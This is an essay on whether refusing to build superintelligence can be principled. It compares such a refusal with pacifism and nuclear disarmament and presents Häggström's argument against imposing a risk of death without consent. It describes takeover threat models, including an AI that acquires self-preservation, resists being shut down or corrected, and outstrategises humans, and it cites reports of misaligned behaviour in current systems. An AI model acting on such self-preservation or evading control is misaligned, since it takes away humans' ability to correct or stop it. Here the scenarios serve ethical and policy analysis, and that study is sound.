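# Refusing to build superintelligence: the moral case and whether a refusal could last

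## Superintelligence and the ways of refusing it

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company or persuading a crowd. There is no agreed example yet, but several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build one. Many people want them to stop. A few go further and hold that nobody should build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, much as a pacifist refuses war whatever the enemy does. This position is called a principled halt. Most calls to stop AI are weaker than this.

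Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want. Loss of control means that an AI pursues its own ends and humans can no longer correct or stop it. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the extreme case in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said the AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

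On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. This is superhuman work by any ordinary standard, but it is in a single field where a separate program can check the answer, which isn't possible for most of the work people do for a living.

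### Three premises

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has put the case for worry in a form that is easy to test. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, rests it on three claims:

- (1a) It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to a human in the cognitive abilities that matter for taking over the world.
- (1b) People can achieve this in the not-too-distant future.
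- (2) Unless its makers see to it that such an AI's goals are highly aligned with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

If all three hold, then building ever more capable AI without solving alignment risks creating a superintelligence at odds with humanity, and possibly ending humanity. Claim (1a) requires only the abilities relevant to seizing power, so an AI could satisfy it and still be bad at other things, such as writing poetry. Claim (2) includes the word "may", so the conclusion is that there is a risk, not that disaster will happen. In a later essay, *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström complains that science professors keep missing this distinction, even though people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

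He gives two reasons for (1a). Evolution is imperfect and unlikely to have reached the highest attainable intelligence, and thinking is fundamentally information processing, which silicon can do as well as flesh. Brains also consist of simple parts that mindlessly bump into each other, as Häggström (2026) points out in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, so the popular objection that language models cannot be intelligent because they merely predict the next word or multiply matrices is weak. A better objection is that intelligence may not bring power, since a very clever machine still needs electricity, data centres and people who do what it wants. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity or does comparable and permanent damage) and found that few of them consider infrastructure,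 institutions or politics. Häggström answers that AI systems already have access to the internet and its tools, and that a persuasive one could get humans to act for it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows how much a machine could achieve through persuasion against alert opposition.

Häggström sees the most room for reasonable debate over claim (1b). In its favour he cites experts' shrinking timelines, the prospect of AI speeding up its own improvement by doing AI research, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showing exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He grants that exponential curves tend to flatten eventually. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports a counterargument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that large language models are overrated and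 heading for a dead end. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises treating the arrival of such advanced systems as inevitable, and cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI with general human-level ability could come in 2025. There was no agreement by the end of that year that it had arrived.

The Riemann proof counts against the strong form of LeCun's view, but less against the milder claim that progress will be slow wherever machines can't check answers. A later arrival would give alignment researchers more time, though it would not in itself make superintelligence safe. In Häggström's example, if the breakthrough slips to 2070, they have decades to find a solution of middling difficulty. So (1b) bears on how urgent a refusal is, and much less on whether superintelligence would be dangerous once built.

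That leaves claim (2), which has the most theory behind it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to want certain other things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out how trouble would follow:

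1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas with his golden touch, so the AI gets a goal that is slightly or badly wrong.
2. Whatever the goal, the AI acquires the usual instrumental ones, self-preservation among them.
3. It improves itself until it is far more capable than any human.
4. People notice the error and try to shut the system down or change its goal, and it resists, because a machine that has been switched off achieves nothing.
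5. Being much the better strategist, it wins.

Häggström adds laboratory evidence that present systems sometimes behave in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to train this out of them.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that a system could know what people value without sharing those values, just as humans know that pigs would rather not live in factory farms but keep them there anyway. Häggström notes that superior intelligence would bring kindness to humans only if there were an objectively true morality, a sufficiently intelligent machine could know it, that knowledge compelled the machine to act, and the morality favoured humans. Any of these conditions could fail. He still gives some credence to alignment turning out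 to be easy, mostly because the question is so hard that everyone may be confused about it.

Another gap in (2) is the step from conflict to destruction. States have had clashing goals for centuries and mostly have not annihilated one another. But states often leave each other alone because a war would hurt both sides, and a machine that far outclassed its opponents might have no such reason to hold back. So this objection is reassuring only if we also deny (1a).

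Bareis and colleagues complain more generally that the literature is full of bold, unsubstantiated claims and relies on human-like pictures of AI, in which machines wake up and fear death. That criticism is fair for some of those papers. But Häggström's three claims don't depend on AI being conscious, and the review covers only papers found by a database search in September 2024, before much of the recent evidence on how AI agents behave.

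### Estimates of the risk

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September 2026 the BBC asked him about Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hinton replied that 10% did not seem unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to estimate it properly, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

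Christiano's estimates are higher and have risen. La Nouvelle Tribune gives his September 2026 figure as 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Spread evenly, 15% over three years is a little over 5% a year, so his estimate had roughly doubled in two months. If the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, he thinks the odds are roughly even.

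These figures measure different things. Hinton's and Coxon's refer to extinction, Christiano's to a takeover that some or most people might survive, and the periods range from one year to thirty. Laboratory leaders tend to warn without giving a number. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 post, reported by Common Dreams, that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity may lose control of it. Coxon claims that executives who speak carefully to the press express fear in private, but outsiders cannot check this. Mitchell, by contrast, calls the claim that AI will destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk at all that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies with the people who control the software.

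Estimates of the extinction risk from superintelligence range from about zero to about a half. There are no past cases to base them on, and the people who give interviews about extinction are not a random sample of the field. An argument for refusing to build superintelligence is therefore stronger if it would still hold at a 1% risk, whether or not experts agree on the number, than if it requires the risk to be 15%.

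### What each position would stop, and for how long

People who accept some version of the worry want quite different things done about it.

| Position | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing outright; frontier work slows down | When safety work has caught up |
| Moratorium | Training of the most advanced models, or advanced development generally | After a set period, or when those in charge decide to resume |
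| Conditional prohibition | Development of superintelligence | When the stated conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Development of superintelligence | Never |
| Personal refusal | One person's own contribution | When that person has a change of mind |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026. The best-known moratorium proposal is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked for a six-month pause. According to The Decoder, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models with no end date, negotiations with China to make the halt international, and time for society to deliberate. A bill before the US Congress would combine a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI development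 until safety rules exist.

Alarm is a poor guide to which row a person belongs in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for many years, is about as alarmed as anyone. Yet MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, and that reason for refusing might not apply in a later decade. Häggström goes further in one respect, because he would not simply let the companies proceed even if alignment were solved. He also worries about concentrated power, what would give life meaning once machines do everything, and uprooting people's lives without their consent. He leaves open whether humanity should ever proceed.

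Coxon's resignation is an example of personal refusal. He said the companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. An individual can keep up such a refusal for life, whatever the rest of the industry does. But his stated reason was a probability, and someone who leaves over a 10% risk could consistently come back if the risk fell to one in a billion.

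The table does not show what happens when a rival keeps building, and a principled halt is defined by its response to that. It could in theory end for another reason, such as proof that the technology is safe, but not because someone else was about to build superintelligence first. If a government passed a permanent ban and repealed it the day another country started building, the ban would never have been a principled halt, even though the law called it permanent.

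### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely signed of these calls is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition.

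The list is politically strange. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers alive, along with Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. In a poll of Americans that the institute released at the same time, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is a stretch, because people who don't endorse the status quo don't necessarily oppose a race, and only the 64% figure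 matches the Statement.

The prohibition that the Statement calls for is conditional. Stuart Russell, a signatory and the co-author of a standard AI textbook, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Statement does not specify who would judge when consensus is broad enough or how to measure buy-in. Its target is also a little unclear, because the preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". An AI could meet the second definition years before the first.

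In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger and signatory Zvi took the prohibition to forbid any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He thought in 2025 that a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. But anyone who now agrees with Christiano about next year would have to conclude that, by Zvi's test, the prohibition could already cover the next large training runs.

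The Statement is weaker than a principled halt in two ways. It allows the prohibition to end, and it doesn't address what a company or country should do if others ignore it. A signatory could support a worldwide ban and still think that, without one, America should build superintelligence before China does. The wording "not lifted before" also makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the prohibition, without promising that meeting them would be enough. People who would never build superintelligence could therefore sign alongside people who hope to, and both did. In the press release, Bengio discusses what science must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, in the same release, calls it "a frontier too far" and says that by definition it would be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If he is right about that, no scientific consensus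 could ever meet the first condition.

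## What pacifism is and how far it carries over to AI

Stephen Fry and Yoshua Bengio could sign the same statement because it leaves open whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Pacifists disagree about war in much the same way, and philosophers have named each side and developed its arguments. Few authors explicitly compare refusing superintelligence with pacifism. The online essay *Astronomical Waste and Conscientious Objection* comes close, but its conscientious objector refuses to join a fight against AI, for fear of disrupting technological progress that people need. A more relevant comment on the essay describes the commenter's grandfather, who refused to fight in the Second World War. The commenter thinks his refusal made sense then but doubts that the approach helps with human-level AI, given the stakes.

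### Kinds of pacifist and their counterparts

Fiala (2014), in *Contingent Pacifism and Contingently Pacifist Conclusions*, reserves the term "absolute pacifist" for people who think war is always wrong, whatever the details of a particular war. Some of them accept very hard consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites Michael Allen Fox, who concludes that even military action to protect people from acute and systematic human-rights violations is wrong. The matching view about AI is that building superintelligence would always be wrong, even if a rival were about to build it or everybody agreed that it was safe. Stop AI, a protest group committed to non-violence, comes closest to this view. Its members want governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, and they believe human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence. But they also want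 the ban in order to prevent extinction and mass job loss, and those reasons would no longer apply if somebody found a way to avoid both.

Contingent pacifists accept that a war could be just, but deny that any realistic war is. Larry May, in *Contingent Pacifism* (2015), reaches this view from just war theory, which permits war only under conditions such as a just cause, last resort and the protection of civilians. A common version of the argument is that modern war fails these conditions because aerial bombing and weapons of mass destruction kill civilians along with soldiers. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, summarized the view: "the possibility of a just war is conceded but not under present circumstances". A contingent refuser of superintelligence would say that building it could be right in principle, but that no realistic project meets the conditions. The *Statement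 on Superintelligence* takes roughly this position, with scientific consensus and public buy-in as its conditions.

A contingent pacifist can support a war. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein considered themselves pacifists, but both backed the war against Nazi Germany. Fabre (2014), in *Jan Narveson, ‘Pacifism’*, complains that rejecting war under current circumstances is so similar to just war theory that it is unclear what remains of pacifism as a distinct doctrine. The same complaint could be made about Stuart Russell's interpretation of the Statement as requiring only adequate safety measures. Fiala doesn't count people who merely oppose one particular war as pacifists. By the same standard, someone who only wants to stop China's next large training run, or only OpenAI's, isn't refusing superintelligence.

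Nuclear pacifists single out one kind of weapon. The peace scholar David Cortright, for example, takes an absolute position on nuclear war and a "conditional and pragmatic" one on other conflicts. Many people who want a ban on superintelligence likewise single out one kind of AI and are content to keep the rest. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that AI in general is "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness".

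Nuclear pacifists disagree about whether a state may keep the bomb as long as it never uses it. The difference between having and using matters much less for superintelligence. Unlike a warhead, a superintelligence could have the wrong goals, and it might act on them while its makers were still testing it. Refusing only to release the system to the public would therefore leave much of the danger in place.

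Purely personal pacifists won't fight but don't condemn those who do. Some religious traditions ask this of their clergy but not of ordinary believers. The AI counterpart is an engineer who won't work on superintelligence but doesn't judge colleagues who will. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, fits only the first half of this description, because he accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Critics find personal pacifism incoherent because if killing in war is bad enough that I may not do it, you shouldn't be allowed to do it either. It's even harder to treat work on superintelligence as a private matter if you think your colleagues' work could kill you.

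### Constraints and goals

None of these labels explains why a rival's behaviour should make no difference. For that we need a distinction from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick contrasted treating the protection of rights as a goal with treating rights as constraints on one's own actions. In his example, a mob will rampage through a neighbourhood, killing and burning, unless somebody punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Someone whose goal is to minimize rights violations should punish him, because one violation is better than many. Someone who accepts a constraint against punishing the innocent may not, even to prevent others from committing more violations.

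Suppose a government objects to dangerous superintelligence. If its goal is to minimize how much exists, it should build one system whenever that would prevent two worse ones. So it has to watch its rivals and may have to change its policy in response. A government that accepts a constraint against building superintelligence can ignore its rivals when it decides whether to build, though it may still do a great deal to stop them by other means.

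Sander Beckers argues in *AAAI: an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence* that humanity should not create an AI, because extreme suffering could result and the possible benefits don't outweigh it. He then uses goal-based reasoning to conclude that anyone who takes this argument seriously should try to build one anyway, since no individual controls what humanity does. A reader who accepted a constraint against building AI could agree with everything he writes about suffering and still refuse to build one.

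People whose goal is to reduce the danger can still refuse in every case that comes up, if building never reduces it. But they would change their answer if a rival made building the less dangerous option. They could also adopt a rule with no exceptions. A rule against war might produce the best results in the long run even if breaking it sometimes looked attractive. The same approach seems sensible for AI, because a government that allows itself an exception whenever its own system looks safer than the enemy's will probably always judge its own to be safer. Such a rule works like a constraint for as long as people follow it, but it is hard to explain why they should follow it when breaking it would clearly do more good.

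US Vice President JD Vance told AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) treats this as a rule against doing the evil oneself, and mocks the idea of creating an evil god to save the world from it. The standard complaint about such rules is that their followers care more about keeping their own hands clean than about what happens to other people. Pacifists often answer that the world would be better if everyone followed such rules. That is true, but it doesn't help much when a rival won't. A stronger answer is that the rule exists for the sake of the victim. The main reason not to punish an innocent man is what it would do to him, not what it would do to the punisher's conscience.

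### Giving up the bomb alone

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez made the most careful case for accepting a constraint at a terrible price. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, argue that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent whatever the Soviet Union does. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, whatever good this might achieve or evil it might prevent.
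2. Western deterrence includes a threat to kill Soviet civilians in huge numbers. It doesn't consist only of threats against military targets.
3. The threat isn't a bluff. A president might privately resolve never to carry it out, but the system depends on many other people who are ready to do so.
4. Intending to do something wrong if certain conditions arise is already wrong, even if they never arise.
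5. So keeping the deterrent is wrong, even if nobody ever fires a missile. Calling it a lesser evil, or a step towards disarmament, doesn't excuse it.
6. So the West must give it up, whether or not the Soviets give up theirs.

The first premise makes the conclusion unilateral. In *The Crime of Deterrence*, Bishop (1988) traces it to a moral tradition in which a good end never justifies means that are evil in themselves. The fourth premise extends a ban on killing to a ban on threatening. The philosopher James Hanink combined the two bans in the title of his review of the book, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*.

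The three men thought the Soviet threat was real. The New York Review of Books quotes their dilemma: common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets but also forbids intending to kill innocents. They held that the duty must give way, because people can pursue it by other means or fall short of it, while the prohibition allows no exceptions. That could mean living under Soviet domination, which few people were willing to accept, even within the men's own church. According to *Just Say No*, a hostile review in Crisis Magazine, when America's Catholic bishops set up a committee on war and peace, its chairman's one ground rule was that it would never support unilateral nuclear disarmament.

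Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the first premise. They think that if threatening to kill millions prevents a war that would kill millions, the threat is right, even if carrying it out would be wrong. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace by making states cautious. No state has used one in war since 1945, which is consistent with his view but could also be luck. *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons* warns that an accidental launch could start a full nuclear war even in peacetime.

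Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also deny that anyone can work out which evil is lesser, because lost freedom and lost lives have no common scale. A consequentialist can reply that we don't need an exact scale to see that a hundred million deaths are worse than ten. But the case for deterrence still depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

The last step of the argument for unilateral disarmament applies to AI. If building superintelligence is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when a rival is building it. But the argument's first premise is about intention, and the people at Anthropic or OpenAI don't intend to kill anyone. Extinction would be an unwanted side effect. Under the principle of double effect, the just war tradition judges unintended deaths more leniently and permits some of them for a sufficiently good reason. Some pacifists reject this excuse for war on the ground that everyone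 knows beforehand that war will kill civilians, but nobody knows that superintelligence will. So the case for a principled halt needs a different first premise, perhaps that it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

### Narveson's objection

Jan Narveson's *Pacifism* (1965), the best-known attack on pacifism, argues that the position contradicts itself. It starts from the idea that violence is wrong because people have a right not to suffer it. But having a right, he says, includes having a right to prevent others from infringing it, by force if necessary. So a pacifist who tells everyone never to use force grants people a right while denying them part of it. Narveson accepted that individuals may choose not to defend themselves, but he objected to making that choice a principle for everybody.

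Fabre thinks Narveson's argument shouldn't persuade pacifists. Pacifists deny that having a right includes a right to do whatever is necessary to protect it, so Narveson has to argue for that claim rather than assume it. The claim also permits too much, since it would allow me to kill dozens of innocent bystanders to stop you pinching my nose if there were no other way. Fabre adds that pacifists can object to killing without objecting to all force, so they can support the police and punishment. In 2013 Narveson conceded that "contradictory" was "perhaps going too far", though he still called pacifism self-defeating.

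She still expects pacifists to say what they would do if a murderer attacked their mother, or if Hitler invaded.

The AI version of the objection is that if superintelligence is so dangerous, someone should build a safe one first and use it to stop the dangerous ones. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, that developers with good intentions shouldn't hold back too much, so that their systems can at least counterbalance those of less well-meaning organizations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* similarly thinks that making sure someone builds the good product is more robust than trying to prevent anyone from building the bad one.

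Fabre's reply is even stronger here than it is for war. Ordinary self-defence harms the attacker, but someone who builds a superintelligence for defence endangers people who haven't attacked anyone. They are like the bystanders in her example, except that they are nearly all of humanity. The builder's right to survive isn't enough to justify endangering them.

It's also doubtful that building first would reduce the risk. Suppose a rival will certainly finish a superintelligence with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a more careful developer could finish one earlier with a 10% risk. If the careful developer's system is sure to stop the rival's, the total risk falls from 20% to 10%. If it doesn't stop the rival's and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 28%, because the chance of surviving both is 90% times 80%, or 72%. With these made-up numbers, building first helps only if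 the careful developer is more than about 44% confident that her system would stop the rival's.

She may well be less confident than that. A system that could reliably shut down every competing project would need enormous power over governments, including those that never threatened her. Each laboratory can also make the same calculation, treating itself as the careful developer and everyone else as the rival. But this argument depends on the odds, so a large enough gap between the two risks would defeat it for anyone who doesn't accept a constraint that holds whatever the odds.

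### Where the comparison strains

Comparing the refusal to build superintelligence to pacifism may not help the case for refusal. *On Pacifism* (Blog of the APA, 2026) reports that very few of the people who have thought hardest about war conclude that it is never permissible, and that both absolute and contingent pacifism are "hard to defend". This would count against refusing superintelligence if it were exactly like refusing war, but two of the differences between them make refusing superintelligence easier to defend.

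Pacifism is harder to carry over to AI in one respect, because war is certain to kill people, while building superintelligence only might. A constraint against killing has a fairly clear boundary, but a constraint against risking people's lives needs a threshold, because driving to work also risks other people's lives and nobody thinks it's always wrong. The refusal then depends on an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree enormously about the size of the risk from AI. But it still doesn't have to depend on what rivals do. A government could decide never to build anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and keep to that however close its rivals came.

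The stakes also make up for some of the uncertainty. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

Some pacifists already reason from uncertainty. Cheyney Ryan points out that a person who kills an aggressor acts before the attack has been carried out, and so never knows for certain that the killing was justified. Other pacifists presume that war is wrong and put the burden of proof on those who want to fight. For AI, this would mean that developers have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Such a presumption is a more natural model for refusing superintelligence than absolute pacifism, but it would not make the refusal permanent, because a developer might one day meet the burden of proof.

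Refusing to build superintelligence is easier to justify on grounds of self-interest than disarming alone, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger its builder. A country that disarms alone gives up its own protection, and others may benefit at its expense. Miotti argues that if any country develops superintelligence, every nation is under threat, the builder included. So self-interest, which usually counts against pacifism, may favour refusal here, making it more attractive to governments with no interest in moral philosophy. But this won't persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control, since it will see superintelligence as a weapon it can use. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) raises a similar objection to a proposed moratorium on new data centres, claiming it would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage.

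The other helpful difference is that a country can refuse to build superintelligence and still defend itself with an army, spies, sanctions and ordinary military AI, whereas an absolute pacifist who gives up all force has only non-violent resistance left. Even some pacifists keep coercive options. *Opportunity Costs Pacifism* responds to the charge that pacifism leaves a country defenceless by pointing to economic sanctions, criminal prosecutions and expulsion from international bodies, and it doesn't rule out threatening military force.

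Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often want to use such means. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) commits its parties never to develop superintelligence "by any means", and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent countries outside the treaty from doing so. People who support this resemble pacifists in refusing to build superintelligence, but they may accept force to stop others from building it. Narveson's charge that pacifists won't protect what they value therefore applies much less to them. It would apply fully only if building another superintelligence were the only way to stop a rival's.

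### A rival, a proof and an asteroid

Suppose a rival is three months from finishing a superintelligence. Someone whose refusal is absolute or nuclear-style still won't build one, though she can warn people, negotiate and press for sanctions. A contingent refuser has to ask whether building one would help, and it probably wouldn't. A developer trying to win a three-month race will have little time to check the system, so the careful developer's 10% risk in the earlier example could easily rise above the rival's 20%.

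The refuser's position is harder if the rival can keep control of its superintelligence. If the rival loses control, a second system built in a hurry would probably not have saved anyone, but if it keeps control, the refuser may have to live under foreign rule that she could perhaps have prevented. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez were prepared to accept that kind of outcome, but a person who would refuse only because superintelligence might kill everyone has no obvious reason to accept it.

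Suppose instead that researchers prove a particular design safe. War has no real parallel to this case, because a superintelligence could be safe and still be a superintelligence, while a war that couldn't hurt anybody would hardly be a war. A constraint against endangering people would no longer apply to this design, so the refuser could build it without breaking the constraint or giving in to a rival. Her refusal would therefore have been principled even though it ended.

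To keep refusing, she would need an objection that doesn't depend on danger. Zvi offers a possible one in *Being Against Handoverism*. Handoverism is the plan of letting AIs take charge, and he says that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids this without being at least as doomed as handoverism. Someone who objects to giving power even to well-behaved machines would want proof that humans stay in charge as well as proof that nobody dies, while an absolutist would refuse even with both proofs.

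In the last case there is no rival, but an asteroid will kill everyone unless somebody builds a superintelligence to deflect it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the more modest argument that holding back AI might deprive humanity of tools against threats such as asteroids. This is weak as a practical argument because it doesn't show that deflecting an asteroid takes superintelligence. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. But if superintelligence were the only way, refusing to build it would mean certain death for everyone, while building it with a 10% risk of killing everyone would give each person a 90% chance of living. The people at risk would be the same people who stood to be saved, and nearly all of them would presumably agree to it.

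A critic might doubt that many refusers would let the asteroid hit, and the critic would probably be right. Nozick himself left open whether constraints still hold when breaking them is the only way to avert a catastrophe. But a refuser who makes an exception for the asteroid would seem to have to allow building superintelligence too, if a rival's were as certain to kill everyone as the asteroid and building another were the only way to stop it.

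She can reply that the two cases differ in practice. People are building the rival system, so other people can still persuade, pay or force them to stop, and nobody could be sure that a second superintelligence would stop the first without causing the same disaster. This reply is good against any rival governments are likely to face. But it makes her refusal contingent in the philosophers' sense, because she admits that a rival could in principle change her mind and claims only that no realistic rival will.

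## The argument from imposing a risk of death without consent

A principled halt might rest on a rule against gambling with other people's lives. It can't rest on a rule against intending to kill, because people at AI companies don't intend to kill anyone. Häggström argues from a rule against such gambling in his 2025 paper, which begins with a scene in the back seat of a taxi.

Häggström asks you to imagine travelling with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you. You say no. Häggström argues that Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, had even more reason to hold back. The driver knows the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Altman would also be risking eight billion lives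 rather than four, and he had asked hardly anyone for consent, while the driver at least asked his passengers.

The taxi analogy makes refusal look easier than it is, because five minutes are worth almost nothing and a very capable AI could, as Häggström admits, be worth a great deal. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, but the driver should still ask the passengers first.

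Häggström doesn't number his premises, but his argument comes to roughly this:

1. It is wrong to expose other people to a risk of death unless the risk is very small or they have agreed to it.
2. Building superintelligence with today's methods would expose everyone alive to a risk of death that is not very small.
3. Most people have not agreed to this, and nobody with the authority to do so has agreed for them.
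4. So it is wrong to build superintelligence with today's methods.

None of the argument's premises is about rivals. If the premises are true, a developer can't excuse himself by pointing to another company doing the same, just as the driver can't excuse himself by pointing to another taxi about to jump. The argument could therefore supply the first premise that a principled halt needs.

### How small is very small?

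The first premise has to permit very small risks. Otherwise it would forbid everyday acts such as crossing a street, which has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Häggström's example is the wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 that helped start the First World War. He puts the chance of such a chain of events above 10⁻³⁰, and he wouldn't object to an AI model whose risk of ending civilization was 10⁻³⁰.

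A one-in-a-million risk is harder to judge. For eight billion people, it comes to 8,000 expected deaths, the average number if we could repeat the same gamble many times. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he won't call the gamble wrong based on this calculation alone.

He hesitates because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can justify almost anything. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. By similar reasoning, a stranger could persuade you to hand over your wallet by promising to repay you with magic. However unlikely his story, he can always name a prize big enough to make the trade look like a good bet. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, but decision theorists still disagree about what the flaw is.

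Counting future generations makes this worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Using that figure instead of eight billion, a one-in-a-million risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. Some of his larger estimates include space colonies and minds running on computers, and on those even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ comes to trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took such sums literally could not justify even ordinary activities with tiny risks, such as crossing the road. Häggström has some sympathy for this way of thinking but now considers it an impractical detour, since he fears that AI could kill people alive today.

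The puzzle matters much less at the levels of risk people actually argue about. Russian roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing the player, and we don't need a theory of tiny probabilities to see that forcing someone to play is wrong. Someone who refuses to build superintelligence and puts the risk at 10% is in a similar position. If she puts it at one in a million, she has to rely on the expected number of deaths, which makes her case weaker.

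In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. His reason is mostly curiosity about questions such as what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He also imagines a future model proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The more such answers ordinary AI can supply, the less there is to gain from risking catastrophe to build superintelligence.

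Häggström describes the bargain differently, as accepting a 2% risk in the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. That is closer to what Aaronson wrote a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. Some readers had mistaken the 2% for his estimate of the risk, and Zvi asked him why it was so low. Aaronson then made a separate estimate, giving about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead, with "extreme caution".

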